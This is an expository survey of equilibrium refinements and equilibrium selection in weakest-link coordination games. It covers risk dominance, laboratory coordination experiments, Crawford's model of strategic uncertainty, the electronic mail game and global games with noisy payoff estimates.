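The results are more varied when players move in turn and are unsure of each other's payoffs. With a probability close to one, the payoffs are nearly those in the model, but with a small probability they are quite different, by up to some fixed amount. Which equilibria are near strict depends on what the players may know privately:

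| What a player may know privately | Equilibria without randomising that are near strict |
|---|---|
| Anything, including facts about the others' payoffs | All Nash equilibria |
| Only their own payoffs, which are independent of the others' | Those that are trembling-hand perfect for some payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones |
| Only their own payoffs, which may be correlated with the others' | The same, except that different players' mistakes may be correlated |

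Here trembling-hand perfection applies to complete plans, so that a mistake is a slip from one plan to another.

The leader-follower game shows why private knowledge matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that high effort would harm the follower. Only the leader knows whether this is so, and in that case has a private reason to choose high. A follower who sees high effort then concludes that the rare case has occurred and chooses low. Expecting this, a leader with the ordinary payoffs also chooses low. The same holds if the chance is one in a million, because the follower considers it only after seeing a move that would otherwise not happen. The equilibrium that Selten's definition excludes is therefore near strict. If followers know their own payoffs, they learn nothing relevant from the leader's choice, so a follower with the ordinary payoffs would choose high after high and the equilibrium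 is not near strict.

Fudenberg and colleagues allow for correlated payoffs because players may, for example, have gone to the same school or learned game theory from similar teachers. Correlation greatly affects how many mistakes the equilibria in the running example can tolerate. If the others always err together, high effort remains the better choice at all-high until they err 75% of the time, and becomes the better choice at all-low once they err 25% of the time. These thresholds are the same for three players and for a hundred, so all-high is fragile in large groups only if people's mistakes are at least partly independent.

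### Assuming only that players are rational

All the results so far assume that the players' expectations about each other are correct, as they are in an equilibrium. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) assume only that the players are rational, that they know the others are rational, that they know the others know this, and so on. They start from a common procedure that deletes every weakly dominated choice, then repeats this in the smaller game until no weakly dominated choices remain.

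They then introduce a small probability that a player's payoffs differ from the model's, and otherwise keep them exactly the same. A combination of choices survives the procedure in some sequence of games approaching the original if and only if it survives a shorter procedure in the original game. The shorter procedure deletes weakly dominated choices once, and then only strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A small doubt about the other players can reverse a player's preference when two choices are otherwise tied, but not when one is better by some margin.

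When effort is free, low effort is weakly dominated, so the first round of deletion leaves only high effort. All-high is then the only prediction, even without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. When effort costs 1, low effort is better if somebody else chooses low, and high effort is better if nobody does. Neither choice is dominated, so the procedure deletes nothing. With three players, all eight combinations of choices remain, and six of them are not equilibria.

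In a mixture of the two cases, the procedure can still leave high effort as the only prediction for all three players. Let effort be free for players 1 and 2 and cost 1 for player 3. The first round removes low effort for players 1 and 2. Player 3 can then count on both of them, so high effort gives a payoff of 3 and low effort gives 0, and the second round removes low effort for player 3. If effort is free for only one player, the procedure stops after removing that player's low effort, because the other two still face a coordination problem.

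The prediction for free effort also depends on players having exactly the model's payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg assume only that almost all players have nearly those payoffs. The combinations that survive are then the limits of those that survive the shorter procedure in games whose payoffs approach the model's. If effort costs a small amount, such as 0.01, neither choice is dominated and all eight combinations survive, so all eight also survive in the game with free effort.

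When two people play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies rules out cooperation in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Applying weak dominance only once rules out cooperation only in the last round. Dekel and Fudenberg conclude that, to be robust to doubts about payoffs, an equilibrium refinement can use at most one round of weak dominance.

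### What refinements are for

Many theorists never meant refinements to choose between all-high and all-low, so their inability to do so is not necessarily a failure. Van Damme describes refinements as conditions that an outcome must satisfy to be self-enforcing, meaning that if somebody recommends it to the players, none has a reason to deviate. Some Nash equilibria fail because they depend on a threat or plan that a rational player would not carry out, as in the game with a leader and a follower. All-low has no such defect when effort is costly, because a player who expects the others to choose low loses by choosing high, even if players make rare mistakes.

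This is a fair defence of the definitions, but it weakens one of the main arguments for using Nash equilibrium. Nash argued that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know it should have no reason to depart from it. Van Damme points out that this argument requires a theory that selects one equilibrium in each game. A player in a weakest-link game who learns that all-high and all-low are both self-enforcing still does not know which to play.

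Theorists have also criticised refinements as ad hoc, since each one formalises a particular line of reasoning about mistakes. Kohlberg and Mertens listed properties that a good solution should have, but did not feel ready to derive their concept from axioms. Their stable sets lacked some of these properties, and Mertens later changed the definition to satisfy them all. Govindan and Wilson work in the opposite direction, from axioms to solutions. They consider any theory that assigns to each game one or more closed, connected sets of equilibria, and they impose three conditions on it:

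- Each solution must contain an equilibrium that respects backward induction, in the sense that every player's choice at every point, reached or not, is a best reply to some pattern of vanishing mistakes by the others.
- Adding weakly dominated choices that are strategically irrelevant must not change the solutions.
- Adding players whose choices are strategically irrelevant must not change the solutions either.

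They prove that, for almost all payoffs in games where players remember what they knew and did, every solution that satisfies these conditions contains a stable set in Mertens's sense. They had earlier proved a similar result for two players, and the new theorem covers any finite number. With stronger conditions on irrelevant choices and players, they get sets that survive every small change in payoffs, not only every pattern of mistakes. They prefer stable sets because the sets that survive every payoff change can include weakly dominated choices.

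The axioms give a principled reason to test an equilibrium against every pattern of mistakes, but in the weakest-link game all-high and all-low are each stable, so the theorem excludes neither. Govindan and Wilson call checking for stability in more complicated games "a forbidding task", because it means tracing how the equilibria change under all small mistakes. They suggest first deleting dominated choices, then testing what is left against the mistakes that are plausible in the situation being studied.

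## Risk dominance and the first weakest-link experiments, 1983 to 1990

Selten and Harsanyi wanted a single rational prediction for each game, which other refinements do not provide. In 1988 they published *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, a procedure for picking one equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and choices. According to Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), it was the only refinement that distinguished between the strict equilibria of a weakest-link game. It uses two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, which can favour opposite equilibria.

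### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In a weakest-link game with two effort levels, all-high payoff-dominates all-low for any group size and any cost ratio below 1.

Risk dominance takes account of what players lose if they are wrong about each other. With two players, we multiply the amounts each would lose by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If a = 4 and b = 1, the product is 3 × 3 = 9 at all-high and 1 × 1 = 1 at all-low, so all-high is risk-dominant too. If the cost of effort, b, is 3 instead, the products are 1 and 9, and all-low is risk-dominant although both players would still prefer all-high.

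In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is also the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. High effort then yields a/2 − b on average, which is positive when the cost ratio is below 1/2. Skyrms's hunters have a cost ratio of 3/4, so they should hunt hares.

When the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten follow payoff dominance. They argue that risk matters only to players who doubt which equilibrium the others will choose. If one equilibrium is better for everybody, each player has a clear reason to choose it and to expect the others to do the same, so rational players should have no such doubt. Their theory therefore predicts all-high in every weakest-link game with costly effort, even for a hundred players with a = 4 and b = 3.99, where each would gain 0.01 from success and lose 3.99 if any of the other 99 chose low.

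Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, remark that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this ranking was questionable. A common defence is that players who could communicate would talk each other into all-high, and since they know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. They propose a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is an equilibrium for both people to accept, and both do better than if they both decline, but van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

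Crawford notes that Harsanyi and Selten's arguments for payoff dominance are almost completely separate from their arguments for the rest of their theory. One can therefore easily drop payoff dominance and let risk dominance select the equilibrium.

### Risk dominance in larger groups

For more than two players, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through an imagined process of reasoning, which van Damme and Carlsson work out for games of this kind. Everyone knows that the solution will be either all-high or all-low, but nobody knows which yet. An outside observer forecasts one player's choice by assuming that this player expects the others all to choose high with probability q and all to choose low with probability 1 − q. The observer knows nothing about q, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

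The player chooses high effort if q is above the cost ratio, b/a. The observer therefore predicts high effort with probability 1 − b/a, which is 3/4 when a = 4 and b = 1.

The players can all reproduce this forecast, and they adopt it as their starting belief about each of the others, whose values of q are independent. The probability that all n − 1 others choose high is then (1 − b/a)^(n−1). High effort is worthwhile if this probability is at least the cost ratio:

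(1 − b/a)^(n−1) ≥ b/a,

with a tie if the two sides are equal. In the running example, the left side shrinks by a quarter with each extra player:

| Players | Probability that all the others choose high | Average payoff from high effort | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 2.00 | All-high |
| 3 | 56.3% | 1.25 | All-high |
| 4 | 42.2% | 0.69 | All-high |
| 5 | 31.6% | 0.27 | All-high |
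| 6 | 23.7% | −0.05 | All-low |
| 10 | 7.5% | −0.70 | All-low |

All-high is risk-dominant with up to five players, and all-low is risk-dominant with six or more. The highest cost ratio at which all-high is risk-dominant falls from 0.5 for two players to 0.38 for three, 0.28 for five and 0.13 for fifteen, and it approaches zero as the group grows.

The starting belief is not an equilibrium, because it has players randomising when they have a strict preference. Harsanyi and Selten therefore add the tracing procedure, which begins with a game in which everybody responds to the starting belief and gradually replaces that belief with the others' actual choices. In the two-effort game this changes nothing. All the players have the same best reply at the start, and if they all choose it, it remains the best reply throughout. (Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection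 in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, trace a path with a logarithmic penalty like that in Harsanyi's 1973 proof, and in two-player games that pay nothing on a mismatch it leads to the outcome with the largest sum of square-root payoffs, which need not be the risk-dominant one.)

The dependence on group size comes from a change of assumption during the derivation. Each player first assumes that the others will act together, but the players then treat one another's choices as independent. If they kept the first assumption, group size would not matter. Werner Güth proposed a rule of this sort in 1990, under which all-high is the solution whenever the cost ratio is below 1/2, for any number of players. Güth thought that ignoring group size might be a major deficiency of the rule.

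Güth and Kalkofen had earlier proposed choosing the equilibrium that can withstand the higher rate of mistakes by the other players. In the running example, the equilibria tie with three players, and all-low withstands a higher rate with four or more.

The rules agree for two players but not for five. With five players, Güth's rule and risk dominance favour all-high, while Güth and Kalkofen's rule and the cutoff of 1/n that van Damme and Carlsson derive from private noise about payoffs favour all-low. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how far the players' beliefs and choices are correlated. Risk dominance assigns the players a particular belief without explaining why they would hold it.

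### What groups did in 1990

Experiments that Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison published in 1989, with subjects playing in pairs, supported Hirshleifer's hopeful claim about weakest-link public goods. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found in the same year that larger groups often failed. Most later research builds on the experiments that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990).

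Their subjects, undergraduates at Texas A&M University, chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without communicating. In groups of 14 to 16, each person earned, in dollars,

0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number) + 0.60.

The constant 0.60 kept payoffs positive. If everybody chose 7, each person earned $1.30 for the round. Choosing 1 always paid $0.70, whatever the others chose, but somebody who chose 7 when the lowest number was 1 earned only $0.10. The experimenters announced the lowest number after every round, and the same group usually played for ten rounds.

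Most groups then played five rounds in which effort was free, followed by at least five more at the original cost. Some of these subjects finally played in pairs at the original cost, either with a new partner each round or with the same one throughout, and learned only the lower of the two numbers. Crawford reports the results:

| Stage of the experiment | Chose 7 in the first round | Chose 1 in the first round | What happened later |
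|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, costly effort | 31% | 2% | 72% had reached 1 by round ten |
| Large group, free effort | 84% | 5% | 96% had reached 7 by round five |
| Large group, costly effort again | 25% | 37% | 84% had reached 1 by round five |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 37% | 23% | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner | 42% | 26% | 90% had reached 7 by round seven |

In the first stage, 107 people played in seven groups. In round ten, 1 was the most common choice in every group, so the minimum was always 1. Everyone knew the payoffs and they could have earned $1.30 each, but they earned $0.70 or less.

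The first-round choices already made this outcome likely. Suppose a subject in a group of 15 had known how the 107 people would choose, but not which of them were in the group. The chance that all 14 others would choose at least 2 was about 77%, and the chance that all would choose at least 3 was about 39%. Only the first is above the cost ratio of 50%, so the best choice was 2, which would have earned about $0.75 on average. Choosing 7 would have earned about $0.37. For a subject facing a single partner drawn from the same 107 people, the best choice was 5.

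When effort was free, the groups moved to 7 almost at once, as trembling-hand perfection predicts, which shows that the subjects understood the game. But as soon as effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 37% of the subjects chose 1, even though nearly all had just been choosing 7.

### The predictions against the data

When effort is costly, the refinements described so far and the margin of robustness all treat the seven common effort levels alike. If these tests captured what mattered to players, they should not have favoured any level. But with the same payoff table, the large groups went to 1 every time and most of the fixed pairs went to 7.

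Payoff dominance implies 7 in every stage of the experiment. That prediction is correct when effort is free and for nearly all the fixed pairs, but wrong for the large groups with costly effort. In those groups, 31% of subjects chose 7 in the first round, and choices then moved steadily away from it.

Risk dominance describes where the large groups ended up. At a cost ratio of 1/2, the condition for high effort is (1/2)^(n−1) ≥ 1/2, which holds with equality for two players and fails for three or more. For a group of 15, the left side is about one in 16,000. However, risk dominance predicted the first round much worse than payoff dominance did, because only 2% of subjects began at 1. For random pairs, where risk dominance does not rank the equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten's method selects 4 if payoff dominance has no priority. In the first round, 17% of subjects chose 4, compared with the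 14% expected from random guessing.

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, examined first-round choices more formally and also found that payoff dominance fits them better than risk dominance does. Payoff dominance usually also fits better than models in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Subjects thus began by responding partly to what would be best for everybody, and the groups moved to the risk-dominant outcome only with experience. Harsanyi and Selten's theory describes neither this start nor the later decline, because its players do all their adjusting in their heads before anybody acts.

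### Crawford's explanation of the decline

If all-7 is a strict equilibrium, it is not obvious why a group would leave it, or why a group that left would not stop at 4 or 5 on the way down. Crawford first looked for an answer in evolutionary biology, where a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few mutants in a population that uses it do worse than everyone else.

Suppose that all 15 members of a group choose 7 and one switches to 6. That member's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20. The other 14 drop to $1.10, because they still pay for a seventh unit of effort that now earns them nothing. The member who switched earns less than before but more than the others, so if strategies spread according to relative payoffs, 6 replaces 7, then 5 replaces 6, and so on down to 1. When members of a population play in random pairs, one member who switches affects only one other player at a time. With the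 payoffs of the experiment, every common effort is then evolutionarily stable in a population of four or more.

These results match the data closely, but Crawford did not take them as a literal explanation. Mutations happen to an organism, whereas the students chose to lower their effort, and a student who does so alone loses money. He argued that people choose their efforts but not their beliefs. Two students who see the same minimum may interpret it differently, and one may fear a further fall and choose a lower number. Crawford calls this doubt about other people's choices strategic uncertainty, and it can exist even when everyone knows the exact payoffs.

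In a large group, small differences in belief are enough to pull the minimum down. Suppose 14 people are choosing above the current minimum and each independently has a 5% chance of going below it in the next round. The chance that at least one does so is 51%. It is 13% if each has a 1% chance and 77% if each has a 10% chance. In the first stage, the minimum fell in nine of the 13 rounds in which it still could, or 69%, which corresponds to an individual chance of about 8%.

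The minimum is far less likely to rise, because everyone choosing it has to move up at the same time and nobody else can fall below the new level. In 102 rounds with large groups and costly effort, the minimum rose once, by one unit.

In 1997 Crawford expressed this as an equation for player i's effort in round t:

x_it = α_t + β_t·y_(t−1) + (1 − β_t)·x_i(t−1) + ζ_it.

Here y_(t−1) is the minimum announced in the previous round, and x_i(t−1) is the player's own previous effort. The number β_t, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly players respond to the latest minimum, and α_t is a general tendency to move up or down, which fades with time. The term ζ_it is a random shock that differs between players and averages zero. Its variance measures strategic uncertainty. In Crawford's estimates from the experimental data, the variance began high and declined towards zero as players learned to predict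 each other.

In the simplest case, with β_t = 1 and α_t = 0, everybody aims at the last minimum and misses by a random shock. The new minimum is the old one plus the lowest of the n shocks. The shocks average zero, but if they are normally distributed, the lowest of 15 is on average 1.74 standard deviations below zero, and the lowest of three is 0.85 below. The minimum therefore drifts down while the shocks last, and faster in larger groups. Once the shocks disappear, everybody chooses the last minimum, so it stops changing.

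First-round choices averaged about 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. With normal shocks of that size, a group of 15 would have a first minimum of about 2.6. If all uncertainty ended at that point, the group would settle between 2 and 3. If the standard deviation instead halved every round, to 0.75, then 0.375, and so on, the later shocks would lower the minimum by a further 2.6 in total, more than enough to bring the group to 1. A group of three with the same shocks would start with a minimum of about 3.9 and end near 2.7.

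The outcome thus depends on whether players learn enough to settle on a common effort before the minimum falls to 1. Every common effort is stable once everybody expects it, as the refinements imply, but in a large group the minimum reaches 1 too soon for players to settle on a higher one.

The same model accounts for the random pairs. At a cost ratio of 1/2, the best choice against a randomly drawn partner is the median (middle value) of the whole population's choices, and shocks are as likely to raise the median as to lower it. Fixed partners can also try to influence each other. A player who chooses 7 while the partner is still at 1 earns $0.60 less that round than by choosing 1, but gains $0.60 in every later round if the partner follows. In a group of 15, this works only if all 14 others follow.

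In further experiments published in 1991, Van Huyck and colleagues made payoffs depend on the group's median. The groups of nine had no reason to drift, and over 195 rounds the median never changed within a series of rounds. Groups almost always converged on the median they had started with. This supports Crawford's account, but Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that the payoffs in these games also differed in other ways. Choosing far from the median could bring a loss, and the penalty grew faster than the distance, so the median rule alone may not explain why these groups stayed put.

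### Groups that reach high effort

The decline in large groups is easy to reproduce. Devetag and Ortmann list several teams that used the 1990 payoffs in groups of 6 to 14 people and saw the same decline, as did others who used slightly different numbers of effort levels. Yet they conclude that failure to coordinate is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, because experimenters have found many ways to prevent it.

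The simplest way to help groups coordinate is to let players communicate. When Blume and Ortmann allowed subjects to send a free, non-binding message naming the number they intended to choose, many more groups moved quickly to 7. Such messages can reduce the doubt that starts the decline to lower numbers, without changing which outcomes are equilibria.

Roberto Weber built large groups that chose high effort by starting with a small group that already coordinated well and adding a few people at a time. This worked only if the newcomers could see the group's history. The result fits Crawford's account, in which coordination is at risk in the first few rounds, when many people who know nothing about each other choose at once.

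Charging an entry fee also raised effort in experiments by Cachon and Camerer. Suppose everybody pays $0.90 to play a round of the 1990 game. Choosing 1 then guarantees a loss of $0.20, whereas 7 still earns $0.40 if everybody chooses it. People seem to avoid a certain loss and to expect others to avoid it too. The fee reduces every payoff by the same amount, so it leaves the cost ratio, the equilibria and the risk-dominant choice unchanged, and none of the theories discussed so far predicts that it would matter.

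Other methods make it cheaper to try a high number. Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread the same total earnings over more rounds, so that each failed attempt cost less, and found more coordination on high effort, though it was still incomplete. Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for coordinating, which lowers the cost ratio, and found a similar effect.

These successes do not contradict the 1990 results, because nearly all of them depend on giving people better information about each other or reducing the cost of a wrong guess. Whether failure is rare outside the laboratory depends on how often real groups have such help, and Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that laboratory researchers had done little to study this. Their survey is also qualitative. Many of the experiments changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say how much each change contributed.

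Even in pairs that cannot communicate, risk dominance is an unreliable guide. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross paid subjects 1,000 points for joint success and 800 for the safe choice, a cost ratio of 0.8. Without communication, pairs often failed to coordinate, which agrees with risk dominance. In 2000 Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had subjects play 75 such games in a row, with a safe payoff that changed each time and was sometimes below half the reward for success and sometimes above it. They also shuffled the labels of the choices so that subjects could not choose by habit. In games where the safe choice was risk-dominant, subjects chose the action that led to the better outcome for both players 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten.

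## Global games: payoffs seen with a little noise, from 1989

Harsanyi and Selten assumed the beliefs behind risk dominance. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which the players' beliefs follow entirely from how they receive their information. Soon afterwards Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme used similar reasoning to build a method for choosing between equilibria.

### The electronic mail game

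Rubinstein's game is the generals' problem with computers in place of messengers. Two players face one of two possible games, and only player 1 learns which. In one of the games, their computers automatically exchange confirmations until a message gets lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and then chooses an action.

If one message in a hundred gets lost, the computers send a hundred messages on average. The players then usually know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for dozens of steps. Rubinstein called this "almost common knowledge" and showed that the players may still have to behave as if no message had arrived.

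The same thing can happen in a weakest-link game. Suppose that two players have a = 4 and that high effort usually costs 3, but costs 5 one time in twenty. Only player 1 sees the cost, and the computers exchange messages whenever it is 3. At a cost of 5, player 1 chooses low whatever player 2 does. The probabilities are the same as in the generals' case, so player 2 also chooses low if no message has arrived. High effort is then worth at most 4 × 0.4975 − 3 = −1.01 to player 1 while waiting for the first reply. The same reasoning applies to each later message, as it did for the generals. Low effort is therefore the only equilibrium, although all-high would be one if the cost of 3 were common knowledge.

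If effort usually costs 1, this rare case does no damage, as in the generals' game with payoffs of 3 and −1. The opposite rare case does matter. Suppose that one time in twenty player 1 enjoys effort, so that its cost is −1 and high effort is better whatever player 2 does. A player 2 who has heard nothing thinks it 84% likely that player 1 enjoys effort, and so chooses high. A player 1 who knows that the cost is 1 and is waiting for a reply can then expect at least 4 × 0.5025 − 1 = 1.01 from high effort. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so all-low is no longer an equilibrium.

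Low effort therefore spreads from its rare case if the usual cost is above about 2, and high effort does so if the usual cost is below that. The risk-dominant equilibrium in a group of two also changes at a cost of 2, which is half the benefit.

According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds if the messages have more realistic timing, or if more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. But it depends on who informs whom. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither has to wait for the other's confirmation. If each of the mediator's messages has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, a player who receives one is 99% sure that the other did too. If high effort costs 3, it is then worth 4 × 0.99 − 3 = 0.96, and the players can coordinate on it as long as fewer than a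 quarter of the messages fail.

### Carlsson and van Damme's game

In a global game, as defined in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), payoffs are drawn at random from some class of games, and each player observes them with a little noise. For two players with two choices each, Van Damme and Carlsson proved that as the noise vanishes, repeatedly removing dominated choices leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is true for a wide range of prior beliefs and observation errors, as long as the players think either choice could be dominant.

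Van Damme and Carlsson studied stag hunts with larger groups, in which a safe choice always pays x and a risky choice pays more as more people choose it. In their model, x is equally likely to take any value in an interval that runs from below 0 to above 1. Each player sees x plus a small error. The errors are independent and bounded, with the same distribution and a mean of zero. Everything except the values of x and the errors is common knowledge.

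The two-effort weakest-link game has this form. If we add b to every payoff and divide by a, low effort always yields b/a, while high effort yields 1 if everyone else chooses high effort and 0 otherwise. The unknown x is therefore the cost ratio b/a.

In the running example, let a = 4 and suppose the cost of high effort is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 6. Each player gets an estimate of the cost, with an error equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If the true cost is 1, every estimate lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Every player then knows that all-high and all-low would both be equilibria if the cost were common knowledge.

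### How the extreme cases spread inwards

A player whose estimate is above 4 expects the cost to exceed the benefit and chooses low effort whatever the others do. A player whose estimate is below 0 expects to enjoy the effort and chooses high effort. These ranges are called dominance regions, and at first they don't determine what a player with an estimate of 1 will choose.

Suppose a player in a group of three has an estimate of exactly 4. The other two choose low if their estimates are above 4, so both can choose high only if both their estimates are below 4. The player thinks the chance of this is 1/3 (the next part explains why), so high effort is worth at most 4/3 − 4, which is negative. Low effort is therefore clearly better at an estimate of 4, and also slightly below it. With errors of up to 0.1, it is better down to 3.84. Once all the players have worked this out, low effort is also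 better between 3.84 and 3.70, and so on.

The same process moves up from 0. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 knows that anybody with a lower estimate will choose high, so high effort has an expected benefit of at least 4/3 and an expected cost of 0. The first few rounds for three players are:

| Rounds of reasoning | Low effort is the only choice above | High effort is the only choice below |
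|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.84 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The two boundaries meet at a cost of 4/3. Smaller errors shorten the steps, so the process takes more rounds but still ends at 4/3. At a true cost of 1, a group of three therefore chooses high effort however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero.

### Why the chance is one in n

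If everybody with an estimate below a cutoff c chooses high and everybody with an estimate above c chooses low, a player whose estimate is exactly c needs to know how many of the others have lower estimates.

Since every cost in the range was equally likely beforehand, the player can't infer anything about their own error from their estimate of c. The difference between two players' estimates is the difference between their errors, so the number of others who choose high depends on how the player's error ranks among the n errors in the group. All the errors come from the same distribution and ties have probability zero, so each rank has probability 1/n. The player therefore thinks every number of others choosing high, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely. All n − 1 others choose high only if the player's own error is the highest, which has probability 1/n.

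In the weakest-link game, high effort at the cutoff is therefore worth a/n − c. When this is negative, low effort spreads to lower costs, and when it is positive, high effort spreads to higher costs. Repeated elimination leaves players choosing high effort if c is below a/n and low effort if it is above. With a = 4, the cutoff is 1.33 for three players and 0.80 for five, so if effort costs 1, the group of three chooses high effort and the group of five chooses low.

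At the cutoff, each of the other players is 50% likely to choose high. In a group of five, the chance that all four others choose high is one in five, compared with one in 16 if their choices were independent. The choices are not independent because a player who has overestimated the cost by a lot probably has a higher estimate than everyone else.

Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a player can reach the right choice without working through all the rounds of elimination, by assuming that every number of high choices by the others is equally likely and choosing the best reply. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's principle that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten also began with a uniform belief, but in a global game that belief follows from how players get their information.

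The rule also applies to joint projects that can succeed without everyone. Suppose a hunt succeeds if at least m of the n hunters take part, and only those who take part share the deer. At the cutoff, the number who take part, including the player, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n, so the chance of success is (n − m + 1)/n. With five hunters, this is 1/5 if all of them are needed and 2/5 if four are enough, which doubles the cutoff cost from 0.80 to 1.60. A group of five facing a cost of 1 should therefore hunt if it can spare one member and not hunt if it can't.

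### The cutoff compared with earlier rules

Van Damme and Carlsson compared this result with the earlier selection rules. With a = 4, the highest costs at which three of the theories predict high effort are:

| Players | Risk dominance | Noisy estimates | Güth and Kalkofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
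| 15 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.0002 |

As the group grows, all three rules predict high effort for a narrower range of costs, but the range shrinks at different speeds. Risk dominance and noisy estimates predict the same outcome for most costs, so only games where their predictions differ, such as the running example with five players, can show which describes people better.

Unlike the mixed equilibrium, the prediction from noisy estimates responds sensibly to changes in the game. A higher cost or a larger group can only move it from high effort to low. In the 1990 experiments, the cost ratio was 1/2, so the cutoff of 1/n implies low effort in groups of 14 to 16, and those groups did end up at low effort. For pairs, the cost ratio was exactly at the cutoff.

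### Seven effort levels

With more than two choices, players may switch from one to another at several different estimates, and it is not obvious that elimination from above and below would still meet. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that it does for any number of players and choices, under four conditions that Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, lists:

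- When the others make more effort, raising one's own effort becomes more attractive, or at least no less so.
- At one extreme of the unknown number the lowest effort is dominant for everyone, and at the other extreme the highest effort is.
- A move of the unknown number towards the second extreme always makes higher efforts more attractive.
- Payoffs change continuously with the unknown number.

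The weakest-link game satisfies all four conditions if the cost of effort is the unknown number. As the errors vanish, only one rule for choosing effort survives elimination, except possibly at a few isolated costs where the rule jumps. At each cost, the efforts it prescribes form a Nash equilibrium of the game with that cost.

The proof uses the fact that a player's beliefs about how far the others' estimates are from their own do not depend on the estimate itself. Suppose that elimination stopped with two different rules, one prescribing more effort than the other. We can shift the low-effort rule towards higher costs until it prescribes at least as much effort as the high-effort rule everywhere and exactly as much at one point. At that point, a player under the low-effort rule chooses the same effort as a player under the high-effort rule. But the player under the low-effort rule has a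 lower cost and expects at least as much effort from the others, so that player should want to do more. This is a contradiction, so the two rules must be the same. If some costs were more likely than others beforehand, the argument still works in the limit as estimates become very precise, because all costs within the tiny range that such an estimate leaves open are about equally likely.

In the game with seven efforts, raising one's effort from 4 to 5 always costs b, and it brings a benefit of a only if all the others choose at least 5. Each step up is therefore a two-effort game with the same cutoff, a/n, so the group chooses 7 if b is below a/n and 1 if b is above it. With the 1990 benefit of 20 cents, the cutoff for a group of 15 is 1.3 cents, far below the actual cost of 10 cents.

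An intermediate effort level can be selected if each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose the benefit is still 0.20 and the step up to level k costs 0.01 × k. A group of three takes every step that costs less than 0.067, so it stops at level 6. A group of six takes only steps that cost less than 0.033, so it stops at level 3.

### When the shape of the errors matters

Frankel and colleagues also found that the surviving equilibrium can depend on how the errors are distributed, even as the errors shrink to zero. Two analysts who agree about the payoffs could then predict different outcomes because one assumed evenly spread errors and the other assumed errors that cluster around zero. A player who is about to switch between two choices may also care how many others have moved on to a third. That number depends on the shape of the error distribution and on how far apart the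 switching points are compared with the size of the errors.

*Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) brings together the results on which games are affected by the shape of the errors. The shape never matters if all players have the same payoffs and only two choices, however many players there are. It can matter for two players with the same payoffs and four choices each, for three players with the same payoffs and three choices each, and for three players with different payoffs and two choices each. Judging only by the numbers of players and choices, it could matter in a weakest-link game with seven efforts.

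However, each step in the weakest-link game can be solved on its own. Basteck and colleagues prove that if a game splits into smaller games whose selections do not depend on the errors, and these selections all point towards the same outcome, that outcome is selected in the whole game, whatever the errors. They apply this to a weakest-link game in which players may have different costs and benefits. At each step, each player at their own switching point gives some probability to all the others choosing the higher effort. Basteck and colleagues show that these probabilities always add up to one, even if some players have much larger errors than others. With identical players, each probability is 1/n.

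The step is therefore worth taking for everyone if the players' cost ratios add up to less than one. With a = 4 and costs of 0.5, 1 and 2, the sum is 0.875, so this group chooses high effort. If the last player's cost rises to 2.6, the sum is 1.025 and all three choose low, including the player whose cost is only 0.5. When all the players have the same benefit, the group chooses high effort if its total cost is less than the benefit to a single member. Everyone would be better off with all-high whenever each player's cost is below 4, so vanishing noise rules out high effort in many groups that would gain from it.

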